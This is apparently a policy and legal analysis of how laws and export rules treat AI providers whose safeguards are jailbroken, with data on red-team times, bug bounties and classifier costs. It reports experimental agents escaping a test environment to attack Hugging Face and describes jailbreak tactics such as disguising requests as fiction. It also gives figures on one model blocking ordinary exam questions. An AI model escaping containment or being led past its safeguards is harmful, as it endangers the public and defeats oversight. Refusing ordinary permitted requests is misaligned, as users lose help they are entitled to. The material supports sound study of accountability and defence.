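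In July 2026, experimental OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover this attack either, and that the law's author, Scott Wiener, calls this a mistake. When California sued OpenAI in November, it used older, broader laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs that they had escaped. No user bypassed a safeguard in that case, but the allegations amount to a charge of carelessness, and a state could bring a similar charge against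 a provider that left a known jailbreak unfixed.

SB 53 is fairly favorable to companies that report incidents. An incident isn't itself a violation, but hiding one is, and the reports are exempt from public-records requests. However, the law also lets state officials pass the reports to the federal government, which might worry a company's lawyers. After June, a provider has to consider that a notice to California's emergency office could reach the Commerce Department.

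New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, imposes the same central duty, to "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework (Davis Polk, 2026). In March, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that companies will have 72 hours to report a safety incident but will not need the outside audits that an earlier draft required.

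New York may still become stricter than California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will get broad power to write rules as well as enforce the law. The department could then specify what a framework must contain, which would make it harder for a company to write one without commitments. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

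The fines in these states are much smaller than Europe's. For a company with $20 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $600 million in the EU and $1 million per violation in California.

WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes two new California laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, that create a state-recognized system for auditing AI, including independent verification organizations. Connecticut and Virginia already had similar laws. If verifiers start testing safeguards seriously, their findings could give courts a better measure of reasonable care than a company's description of itself.

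### Texas asks what the developer intended

Texas is the most lenient toward a provider whose safeguards fail. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since January 2026, prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. A company that trained its model to refuse such requests had no such aim, even if a user later got the model to help. The law also bars courts from holding a defendant liable because "another person" used its system in a prohibited way.

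The law also shields a defendant from liability if it discovered its own violation through feedback, testing such as red-teaming, or following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review counts too, but only if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the one for generative AI from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Complying with the framework is not a defense by itself, because the company must also have found the violation through its review.

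This reverses the awkward incentive in export law, where close monitoring can give a provider the knowledge that makes it liable. A Texas developer that looks for problems and finds them is safer than one that never looks. The idea is good, but the law hardly needs it, since the prohibitions already require intent and few honest developers will ever break them. The law also has little need for its presumption that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter," because none of the chapter's prohibitions expressly requires reasonable care.

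Only the attorney general can enforce the Texas law, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties for a violation that cannot be fixed range from $80,000 to $200,000.

### When the company blames the user

None of these statutes prevents injured people from bringing ordinary negligence suits. The main question in most such suits is what a reasonable provider would have done, and the obvious evidence is what other providers do.

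American courts consider industry practice, but they don't always defer to it. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather forecast. The appeals court in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) held the owners liable even though few tugboat owners supplied such radios. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt new devices. If a cheap classifier would stop a well-known jailbreak and no AI company installs it, an American court could find them all negligent. The English *Bolam* rule is more favorable to defendants who follow accepted practice.

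The published frameworks may matter here too. American courts often let a plaintiff use a company's violation of its own safety rules as evidence that it was careless, though those rules don't settle what the law requires. A provider that makes many promises in its California framework therefore gives future plaintiffs more evidence to use against it, so providers have another reason to keep their frameworks vague.

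OpenAI's defense against a lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025, centers on his conduct. The company argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately worked around its safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. Its lawyers say that ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he disguised his intentions to get past the warnings. The family says OpenAI released the model despite concerns about its safety. PC Gamer quotes the filing as blaming his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product.

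"Unforeseeable" is the hardest of those words to defend. A company bans using its product for self-harm, and builds filters to catch it, because it expects some people to try. Disguising a request as fiction or research is also one of the oldest ways to get around a filter. The 100 referrals help OpenAI show that its safeguards were working, but a jury might instead see 100 times when the system detected a boy in danger and the conversation continued.

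The defense could still reduce the damages OpenAI pays without defeating the claim, because California juries divide responsibility among everyone at fault, which can include a user who evaded the safeguards. A state law in force since January 2026 bars defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still argue about causation and other people's fault.

A Georgia judge has rejected the idea that knowing about a flaw makes a company negligent. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. He argued, among other things, that OpenAI had released a system it knew would make things up. The judge replied that this would amount to strict liability, and ruled for OpenAI, partly because it had worked to reduce errors and had warned users about them. The case concerned a mistake,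 not a jailbreak, and a trial court's ruling doesn't bind other courts. But the reasoning fits jailbreaks well, and it would mean that Anthropic's knowledge that someone might jailbreak Fable 5 did not by itself make the release negligent.

A provider that ignores a warning about a specific dangerous user can hardly call the resulting harm unforeseeable. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, saying that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. A San Francisco judge ordered that his account stay blocked and that OpenAI hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI says it suspended the account on the day it first learned of the situation, while her lawyer says it had refused to act for months. The order doesn't find OpenAI at fault, but if the case goes further, the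 outcome may depend largely on which version is true.

No American appeals court seems to have decided whether a successful jailbreak excuses the provider. Under ordinary negligence principles, a jailbreak probably should not automatically excuse the provider or automatically make it liable. The table compares that position with the statutes.

| Law | What a bypass proves | Must the provider report the bypass? |
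|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Not a violation by itself, but the company must prove that its security was appropriate | Within 72 hours, if it exposed personal data and put people at risk |
| FTC Act, section 5 | Some evidence, and much more if the same weakness has been used before | No general duty to tell the FTC |
| EU AI Act | Some evidence; a fine also requires intent or negligence | Only if it led to a serious incident |
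| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nothing by itself; the violation is a broken promise, a false statement or a missing report | Only if it counts as a safety incident, which in California usually means very serious harm |
| Texas AI law | Nothing | No |
| Negligence in US courts | Some evidence, if the provider could have foreseen the bypass and prevented it at reasonable cost | No general duty |

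## What do export penalties and self-disclosures show?

Under the EAR, unlike European privacy law, a provider's care matters mainly after a violation, when BIS decides how to respond. BIS has published its method for setting penalties, and its settlements show how it applies that method. None of the settlements discussed here involves an AI model.

### From violation to penalty

BIS describes the method in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 766*, its guidelines for settling civil cases. Enforcement staff first decide whether the case deserves a fine. They can close it with a no-action letter, send a warning letter, or settle for training and better controls without payment.

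According to the guidelines, many violations are good-faith mistakes or involve "no more than simple negligence or carelessness," and BIS can often resolve these with a letter if there are no aggravating factors. Even a negligent company may therefore pay nothing, which is lenient for a strict-liability regime.

If BIS does seek a fine, the maximum for each violation is a fixed sum or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Peters (2026), who runs export enforcement at BIS, put the fixed sum at about $374,000 in *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, his February 2026 testimony to Congress. The exact figure appears to be $374,474, the amount Hallewell Ventures paid in September 2025 for a single violation.

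The ceiling applies to each violation separately, so the total ceiling for a case with both large and small shipments can exceed twice their combined value. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, exported $45.3 million of products to a Chinese military university and paid $95.3 million, more than twice that amount.

The director of BIS's enforcement office then decides whether the case is "egregious," based mainly on factors that OFAC also uses: willfulness or recklessness, awareness, and harm to the aims of the controls. The base penalty depends on that finding and on whether the company disclosed the violation.

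| | Company disclosed | Company did not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| **Not egregious** | Up to half the transaction value | Up to the transaction value |
| **Egregious** | Up to half the statutory maximum | Up to the statutory maximum |

Finally, BIS adjusts the base penalty up or down, but never above the statutory maximum. It considers the compliance program the company had at the time, whether that program found the problem, what the company fixed and how well it cooperated. It also considers whether it would have granted a license if the company had applied. This last factor could help a provider whose model gave controlled information to an engineer at a Canadian car company, but probably not one whose user worked for a Chinese weapons laboratory.

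### What changed in September 2024

BIS rewrote these guidelines in *Administrative and Enforcement Provisions* (2024). Previously, the base penalty in a non-egregious case could not exceed $125,000 if the company disclosed the violation, or $250,000 if it did not. A company that disclosed an illegal $100 million sale had a base penalty of at most $125,000, but now that penalty could be $50 million. BIS thought the old caps gave companies too little reason to invest in compliance.

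For a company that sells cheap subscriptions, however, the change lowers the amount counted for each sale. The old guidelines put transactions into brackets and rounded up, so a $100,000 sale counted as $170,000. BIS now uses the actual value, so a $20 payment counts as $20.

OFAC still rounds up transaction values when it calculates base penalties. In the earlier sanctions example, 1,000 barred subscribers paid a provider $240,000 over a year, and OFAC's base penalty for an ordinary, undisclosed case was $12 million. Under BIS's guidelines, it would be at most $240,000. Disclosure would reduce the base penalty to $120,000 or less under either regulator, so a provider gains far less by disclosing an ordinary case to BIS than to OFAC.

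BIS also dropped its fixed percentage discounts, such as up to 25% for a first violation, saying that companies had wrongly come to feel entitled to them. Companies can no longer put part of a suspended penalty toward improving their compliance programs, which BIS thinks they should be funding anyway. An AI provider that builds a better classifier after a bypass can therefore ask for credit for fixing the problem but should not expect to deduct the cost from its fine.

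The most important change for self-disclosure is that BIS now treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor, which can raise the penalty or turn a warning letter into a formal case. Before, a company that found a violation and said nothing only gave up the discount for disclosing.

This rule applies only to a company that has "uncovered" the violation. A provider that never looks for bypasses has nothing to withhold, though BIS could still count its poor monitoring against it. The rule also puts providers at risk when the law is unclear, because BIS defines an "apparent violation" to include a possible one, and lawyers disagree about when a model's answer is an export. Suppose a provider finds that a user in Shanghai has extracted details about making carbon fiber, and its lawyers honestly conclude that the information was already public. If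 BIS later disagrees, it might treat the provider's failure to disclose as deliberate.

The guidelines are unclear about whether failing to disclose a violation can also make a case egregious. They list "Factor D" among the factors that deserve substantial weight and describe it as the company's individual characteristics. But since the 2024 changes, Factor D has been the failure to disclose, and individual characteristics have been Factor E. This is probably a renumbering mistake, but it matters because an egregious finding can greatly increase a penalty.

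BIS also made it easier to disclose minor violations at the same time. A company can send a short account of minor or technical violations and combine a quarter's worth into one submission. BIS promises a warning letter or a no-action letter within 60 days. For a significant violation, the company should notify BIS as soon as possible and then has 180 days to submit a full account.

Reporting violations in quarterly bundles would suit an AI provider that keeps finding small bypasses. But BIS reserves this fast track for violations without aggravating factors, such as harm to national security. A company that is unsure which track to use is supposed to choose the slower one, and a provider that had leaked controlled technology to China would usually have to use it too.

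### A few cases make up the totals

In fiscal year 2025 (ending September 30), BIS completed 53 administrative enforcement actions and imposed $108,070,105 in civil penalties, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. The penalties listed for ten companies add up to that total, and Cadence alone accounts for 88% of it. The other nine companies paid an average of about $1.4 million. Most of the remaining actions barred someone from exporting, often a person already convicted of smuggling. BIS also sent 455 warning letters that year, about 45 for every company it fined.

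The calendar-year figures show a sharper increase. Kessler (2026), the head of BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that penalties "imposed by BIS" had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But two-thirds of the 2025 total consisted of criminal fines, forfeitures and restitution, which come from prosecutions. The civil part rose from $10 million to $108 million.

BIS therefore gives $108 million as its civil total for both the fiscal year and the calendar year. The match could be a coincidence, but about $4.4 million of the fiscal-year total dates from late 2024, which the calendar year excludes, so BIS may have used one number twice.

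In July 2026 Kessler said that the year's civil penalties were already double those of 2025. The $252 million that Applied Materials agreed to pay in a February settlement was enough on its own to double the 2025 total.

Penalties have clearly risen, but the totals are a poor guide to an ordinary company's risk because one or two cases dominate each year. BIS's enforcement unit had 299 positions in fiscal 2026, and the administration wants to raise that to 669. Kessler said the unit's officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the government has meanwhile slowed its training and outreach to companies.

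### Most companies that report themselves pay nothing

BIS received about 400 self-disclosures a year in the early 2020s. Matthew Axelrod, who then ran export enforcement, said that three of the 2021 disclosures led to administrative action and none to criminal action (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Hoping New Enforcement Policies Clear Case 'Backlog,' Official Says*, 2022). The rest, more than 99%, ended with a warning letter or a no-action letter.

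Older figures are similar, except those for 2004. The Export Law Blog reproduced BIS data showing that 8 of the 63 disclosures resolved that year led to an administrative sanction, compared with 2 of the 98 resolved in 2005. BIS penalized none of the companies whose disclosures it resolved in fiscal 2006, according to its *Voluntary Self-Disclosure Cases*.

These numbers make disclosure look safer than it is for a company with a serious problem, because many disclosures concern paperwork. Axelrod complained that minor cases were taking up his agents' time, and said BIS had sometimes spent months negotiating over whether a fine should be $30,000 or $40,000. A company that has sent advanced chip equipment to a military supplier can't assume it has a 99% chance of a letter. BIS does not seem to publish a separate figure for serious disclosures, or to have updated the overall share since penalties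 began to rise.

The number of disclosures BIS receives now is also unclear. BIS's *Reporting of Violations of the Export Administration Regulations* (May 2026) estimated 660 respondents a year, but that includes people who send tips about others.

Axelrod's threat to punish companies that don't disclose violations may have led them to disclose more. NYU's *Export Controls Experts Comment on Enhancements to Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policies* cites his figure of nearly 80% more potentially serious disclosures in fiscal 2023 than the year before. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Encourage Self-Disclosures* reports that BIS claimed an increase of nearly 30% in significant disclosures, though that figure may cover a different period. But the government also greatly expanded its controls on Russia and on chips for China in 2022, which gave companies many more rules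 they could violate, so the increase can't be credited to the policy alone.

### Seven settlements compared

Most of these cases involve the Entity List, BIS's list of foreign parties that companies generally cannot supply without a license. The list includes Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, both Chinese companies.

| Company and date | Alleged violations | Value of exports | BIS penalty | Penalty as share of value | Disclosed? | What happened |
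|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | 429 | About $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% | Apparently not | Sold foreign-made hard drives to Huawei |
| GlobalFoundries, Nov. 2024 | 74 | $17.1 million | $500,000 | 3% | Yes | Shipped silicon wafers to a listed Chinese company |
| Integra Technologies, Dec. 2024 | 94 | $6.7 million | $3.3 million, $1.5 million of it suspended | 49% | Yes | Sold transistors to Russian users through distributors |
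| Exyte, Jan. 2026 | 13 | $2.8 million | $1.5 million | 53% | Yes | Helped move parts to SMIC within China |
| Applied Materials, Feb. 2026 | 54 reexports | About $126 million, judging by the penalty | $252.5 million | 200% | No | Sent chip-making machines to SMIC by way of South Korea |
| Teledyne FLIR, Feb. 2026 | Eight camera shipments, plus other failures | Not stated | $1 million | Unknown | Yes, for the camera shipments | Shipped to a listed address, undervalued US parts and failed to keep records |
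| Bosch, 2026 | 109 | $72 million | $36 million | 50% | Yes | Sold foreign-made sensors to Huawei |

Applied Materials and Exyte both supplied SMIC. Applied Materials didn't disclose and paid twice the value of its exports, while Exyte disclosed and paid about half the value of its exports. Other differences between the cases could explain much of that gap.

Applied Materials and Exyte acted very differently. After BIS listed SMIC, Applied Materials kept supplying it by sending machines to a Korean subsidiary for assembly and testing and then on to China (Edwards, 2026, *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape*). The company had concluded that a machine "substantially transformed" in Korea was no longer American, but BIS pointed out that this customs-law test appears nowhere in the EAR. Exyte's Chinese subsidiary knew that SMIC was the final user but did not realize that moving goods within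 China could require an American license, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

Comparing a penalty with the statutory maximum can also overstate the value of disclosure, because the maximum is the starting point only in an egregious case. Edwards compares Exyte's $1.5 million penalty with a maximum of over $5 million. If Exyte's case was ordinary, the base penalty without disclosure would have been up to $2.8 million, so disclosure saved it roughly half. Exyte paid slightly more than half the value of the goods, so BIS must either have adjusted the penalty upward or treated the case as egregious.

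GlobalFoundries and Exyte both disclosed their violations, but GlobalFoundries paid a penalty worth 3% of the value of its exports and Exyte paid 53%, so disclosure can't explain the difference. Seagate apparently did not disclose, yet it paid a smaller share than three of the companies that did. Its penalty was still the largest standalone civil penalty in BIS's history because it had sold so much.

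The table also leaves out almost every company that benefited from disclosing. A company that reports a violation and receives a warning letter doesn't appear in a list of settlements, so the disclosing companies in the table are those whose cases BIS considered unusually serious. Comparing them with companies that stayed silent therefore understates how well disclosure usually turns out. But as with the sanctions settlements, BIS might have treated many of the disclosing companies leniently even without the disclosure.

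The Bosch case is probably the clearest evidence of how much disclosure reduces a fine once BIS has decided to impose one. BIS halved Bosch's fine, in line with the guidelines. The case also shows that a company can be quite careless and still receive that reduction. Rosenbaum, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ's National Security Division Issues First Declination Under New Corporate Enforcement Policy*, report that Bosch's export-control team in the United States had two employees. Other companies had warned Bosch that American rules might cover its products, and one mentioned Seagate's $300 million penalty. Bosch overlooked the warnings because it had no proper process for handling them.

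AI providers receive similar warnings when outside researchers report jailbreaks. A provider that leaves those reports in a shared inbox without acting on them might still have its penalty halved if it later discloses the violation, but BIS would have good reason to ask whether the provider had been reckless.

Several companies have paid substantial penalties for export violations they disclosed themselves. WorldECR (2025), a trade publication, reports that TE Connectivity paid $5.8 million in 2024 after disclosing exports to parties tied to Chinese military electronics programs. Lawyers at Troutman Pepper Locke thought the Exyte penalty was unusual because Exyte had reported itself and the goods were not sensitive. They warned that if BIS becomes tougher on companies that disclose, more companies may fix problems internally without reporting them.

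AI providers can do that more easily than exporters of machines. Exporting a chip-making tool creates customs records, and the tool can later be found in a factory in Shanghai. A forbidden answer may exist only in the provider's logs and on the user's computer.

### Telling the Justice Department

A company that reports only to BIS may still face prosecution. The Justice Department has its own disclosure policy, which it extended to the whole department in March 2026. Prosecutors will decline to charge a company that reports misconduct to them, cooperates fully, fixes the problem and has no aggravating circumstances. Steptoe's *DOJ Confirms New Corporate Enforcement Policy Applies to Export Control and Sanctions* notes that under the previous policy, such a company could normally expect a non-prosecution agreement without a fine, a less favorable result.

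Bosch was the first company to benefit in a national-security case. It told prosecutors about its sales to Huawei before its own investigation was finished, and it later added 66 people to its trade-compliance staff. In return for the decision not to prosecute, Bosch gave up its pre-tax profit from the sales, about $11.4 million. Part of that counts toward the $36 million it owed BIS. The BIS penalty was about three times the profit, so Bosch lost money on the sales even with the discount.

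MLex's *Extreme Networks gets first US 'near-miss' deal in illicit Russia exports case* describes a less generous outcome for Extreme Networks, which had sold equipment and services to a blacklisted Russian weapons manufacturer. Prosecutors gave it a non-prosecution agreement under a part of the policy for companies that nearly qualify for a declination. Appel (2026), in *Extreme Networks accepts DOJ "near-miss" non-prosecution agreement for alleged sanctions violations*, puts the company's penalties from OFAC and the Justice Department at more than $2.5 million.

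A disclosure to BIS alone generally earns no credit from prosecutors, although they may credit one made in good faith. Akin's *DOJ National Security Division Clarifies Voluntary Self-Disclosure Process* reports that the Justice Department confirmed in March that the policy covers national-security matters. Companies should send those disclosures to the department's National Security Division.

A provider that finds a bypass therefore has to judge early whether anyone at the company might have acted willfully. A letter to BIS should be enough if nobody did, but if somebody might have, the company's lawyers would probably want to write to both agencies on the same day.

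### How many violations are 1,000 hidden users?

The BIS cases mostly concern physical goods, which have prices and shipping dates. AI access is cheap, and a customer may use it hundreds of times a month, so the number of violations is very hard to predict.

Suppose BIS has sent a provider a valid letter requiring a license for any use of its model by people in a certain country. Without such a letter, most ordinary use from abroad probably isn't an export. The 1,000 subscribers from the sanctions example live in that country, hide their location and pay the same $20 a month. Each opens 100 sessions during the year and sends ten prompts per session.

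Twice the price of a $20 subscription is $40, so the fixed sum of about $374,000 is the maximum penalty for each violation. The total depends on what BIS counts as a violation.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Statutory ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| The faulty location check, with the whole year as one transaction | 1 | $480,000 |
| Each user | 1,000 | $374 million |
| Each monthly payment | 12,000 | $4.5 billion |
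| Each session | 100,000 | $37.4 billion |
| Each prompt | 1,000,000 | $374 billion |

Only in the first row does twice the value matter. The year's revenue was $240,000, and double that is more than the fixed sum.

BIS has usually counted shipments rather than the goods inside them, so in a settlement it would probably not count each prompt as a violation. GlobalFoundries sent 5,697 wafers and faced 74 charges, and Exyte's 13 violations covered 884 items. Under its guidelines, BIS generally charges only the most serious violation per transaction in cases that settle early, but it reserves the right to bring every charge the facts support if the two sides cannot settle. It also says it will consider that a single innocent error can cause many violations, which would help a provider whose location check failed because of one software bug. But nobody has decided what a "shipment" of AI access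 is. A monthly payment is the closest thing to an invoice, and a session is arguably the closest thing to a delivery.

In an ordinary case, how BIS counts violations matters little because the base penalty depends on the total value of the transactions. It is at most $240,000, or $120,000 if the provider disclosed. In an egregious case, the base penalty can rise to the statutory maximum. Even if BIS counts only users, that is $374 million, more than 1,500 times as much. Disclosure could halve that too, but whether BIS finds the provider reckless affects the penalty far more.

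A provider could face a large penalty even for a low-priced sale, because BIS has imposed penalties well above the value of the goods. Haas Automation, a maker of machine tools, paid $1.5 million over parts worth $29,254 that went to listed parties in Russia and China. The penalty was 51 times the value of the parts but about a tenth of the maximum for the 42 violations BIS alleged. LuminUltra sold $33,661 of water-testing equipment knowing that it was bound for Iran, and made false statements about an export. It paid $685,051 for two violations, over 90% of the maximum.

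A jailbreak usually involves fewer violations than a failed location check. If one user abroad extracts one piece of controlled technology, that is probably one violation, with a maximum penalty of about $374,000. In an ordinary case that the provider disclosed, the base penalty would be at most half the value of the transaction, or $10 if that value is the $20 subscription.

But BIS might not accept $20 as the value. It normally looks at invoices, but if they don't show what a transaction was worth, it may use the market value of the item or the benefit to the company. A manufacturing process that a rival would pay $10 million for could raise the maximum penalty to $20 million. The Hallewell case suggests that BIS doesn't always use these higher values. The company took a Bombardier Global 7500, a business jet worth tens of millions of dollars, from the Maldives to Russia, and paid only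 the fixed sum.

Peters told Congress that the present ceiling is too low to deter violators and that the law on weapons exports allows about $1.2 million per violation. Congress could raise either the fixed sum or the multiple of the sale's value, but only the fixed sum matters for AI subscriptions. Tripling the value of a $20 sale instead of doubling it would give $60 instead of $40, still far below the fixed sum. Raising the fixed sum to $1.2 million would increase the ceiling for 1,000 users from $374 million to $1.2 billion.

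The present rules give a provider strong reasons to avoid looking reckless by testing its location checks, reading its alerts and answering people who report jailbreaks, but much less reason to go further. A provider that is clearly not reckless might pay a small fine or nothing for a bypass, so if it cared only about fines, it would not spend another $50 million on classifiers to prevent a few more bypasses.

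Besides fining a company, BIS can deny it the right to export, and is more likely to do so when the company has committed several unrelated violations. A denial order can cover all of a company's exports or only certain products, countries or customers. How much a broad order would hurt an AI provider depends partly on whether remote use counts as an export, which is unsettled. If it does, the provider could lose its foreign customers for years, compared with the 18 days that Anthropic's license requirement lasted.

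## How far can bypasses be prevented, and how is their seriousness judged?

A court deciding whether a provider spent enough on safeguards needs some idea of how many bypasses more spending would have prevented. Another $50 million spent on classifiers might prevent a few bypasses or nearly all of them. Testers have begun to supply figures, though most are rough and many come from the providers themselves.

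No provider is known to have prevented every bypass. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that the Institute's testers found a universal jailbreak in every system they had attacked. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*. The proof does not show how long a bypass would take to find. That matters because most people who would misuse a jailbreak could not find one that takes a skilled team three weeks.

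### How long the experts need

The Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. On one leading system they took 10 minutes, using an attack that was already public. On another, released six months later, they took more than seven hours and had to invent a new attack. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that companies defend most heavily.

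The gaps between companies are about as wide. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) says the team needed about 30 minutes to break some of the latest models and about five hours to break others. Safeguards can vary as much within a single model, and one took about five hours to break for biological requests but ten minutes for other harmful ones.

More capable models were not much harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The Institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company put into its defenses. The competition data don't prove this, because they weaken the case for capability without testing the effect of effort, but the Institute has helped several of these companies find and fix weaknesses. If the Institute is right,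 robustness is largely a choice companies make, which is the kind of fact a negligence standard needs.

Davies concedes that hours are still a crude measure. Attackers improve too, so a defense that lasts seven hours today may be stronger than one that lasted seven hours a year ago.

Results from 2026 show how hard it is to compare providers. The Institute's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, The Decoder reports. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify the final version. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the testers got that model to answer single hacking questions within a few hours. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but not reliably to complete one. The Institute warned against comparing these results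 with those for GPT-5.5, because its work on Fable 5 was hurried, unfinished and partly based on new methods.

Bug bounties pay outsiders for the weaknesses they find. In one, contestants had made about 100,000 attempts by June 5, over roughly 1,000 hours of work, against safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. They found no universal jailbreak and only two jailbreaks that each worked on a single, simpler task. But the contestants could not fully automate their attacks or go back a step after a block, and some real attackers could do both.

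Anthropic also built an automated attacker that could backtrack. It got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7 under their ordinary safeguards. All three models were capable enough to complete most of the tasks, so Fable 5's lower rate is a fair indication of what stronger safeguards can achieve, at least on a test Anthropic designed.

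Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reported similar robustness in September. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing firm, spent about 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. In four sessions its testers produced a working exploit, but only because a second, weaker model supplied the critical parts. A regulator would have trouble deciding whether those sessions counted as bypasses, because Fable 5.1 had mostly answered requests that Anthropic allows.

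*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 covering 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks, but the study concludes that the remaining weakness is larger than aggregate figures suggest. A provider can have a good average and still barely defend one category, which attackers will look for.

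The US government seems to have published no comparable figures for Fable 5, and the favorable CAISI verdict that Anthropic reported included no number.

### What stronger safeguards cost

Running a classifier over every conversation takes computing power. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an early version of the system Anthropic now uses, reports that the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. They also raised the model's refusal rate on ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points.

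A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described a version that flagged only 0.05% of ordinary exchanges. It needed a fortieth of the computing power of an earlier prototype, which had used about 50% more than the older design. If the two papers' baselines match, the extra computing power needed fell from about 24% to about 1%.

Protection improved as costs fell. Testers found four universal jailbreaks in the older design, after an average of 27 hours each, and one in the prototype, after 100 hours. They found none in more than 1,700 hours on the final version. Four jailbreaks and one are too few for a firm comparison. Experts working outside the bounty program also broke an intermediate version, using automated tools and substantial effort. The researchers all work at Anthropic, and they tested only requests about chemical, biological, radiological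 and nuclear weapons.

Even so, these prices weaken one possible defense. In early 2025 a provider could argue that good classifiers would raise its computing bill by almost a quarter. A provider making that argument now would have to explain why it can't use methods that a competitor has published.

Running the classifiers is only part of the cost, because someone also has to look for weaknesses. OpenAI reports that it spent over 700,000 hours of chip time, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

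Safeguards also hinder users with harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" once made Fable 5 hand over to a weaker model. In a small test on the website seconds0, Fable 5 blocked 43 of 120 ordinary exam questions, including all 15 on high-school biology. Opus 4.8 answered every one. But Anthropic reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. The figures probably differ so much because a weaker model usually answers the requests Fable 5 blocks, so the user gets a worse answer instead of a refusal.

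Some of this over-blocking resulted from launching early. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company blocked almost all biology questions at first because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August a retrained classifier reduced biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Professional biologists benefited less, since Fable 5 still would not help with virology, toxicology or molecular design.

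### The safety margin

A classifier makes mistakes near the line it draws between harmless and harmful requests. Anthropic therefore draws that line well inside harmless territory, so Fable 5 blocks some requests that are very likely innocent. These requests make up the "safety margin." A user who slips just past the classifier only reaches this margin, which is still some way from anything dangerous.

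For example, Anthropic often blocks requests to find software flaws that other tools can find just as well. It considers writing a working exploit much riskier, and it prohibits writing ransomware outright. Someone who tricks Fable 5 into finding an easy flaw has bypassed a safeguard but gained only what a free scanner would have provided, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A jailbreak that produces working ransomware goes past the safety margin and gives the user something Anthropic prohibits.

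A provider with a wide safety margin blocks more requests, so its users will get past a block more often, mostly without consequence. A provider with no margin might record fewer bypasses, but more of them would be dangerous. Any rule that counts bypasses has to account for this difference, because a regulator who looked only at the count would wrongly rank the second provider as safer.

The provider also decides where the margin lies, so when someone discovers an embarrassing bypass, it can claim that the bypass reached nothing important. Anthropic said this about Amazon's bypass, though it backed the claim with tests of other models. Such claims would be easier to check if the provider wrote down the boundary in advance. In July, Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's classifiers should and should not block.

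But the boundary between allowed and blocked uses changes over time. By September, Fable 5.1 let any user look for vulnerabilities in source code, so much of what Amazon's researchers obtained through a bypass in June was probably available without one.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The severity scale that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft and Google in June has four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
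- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

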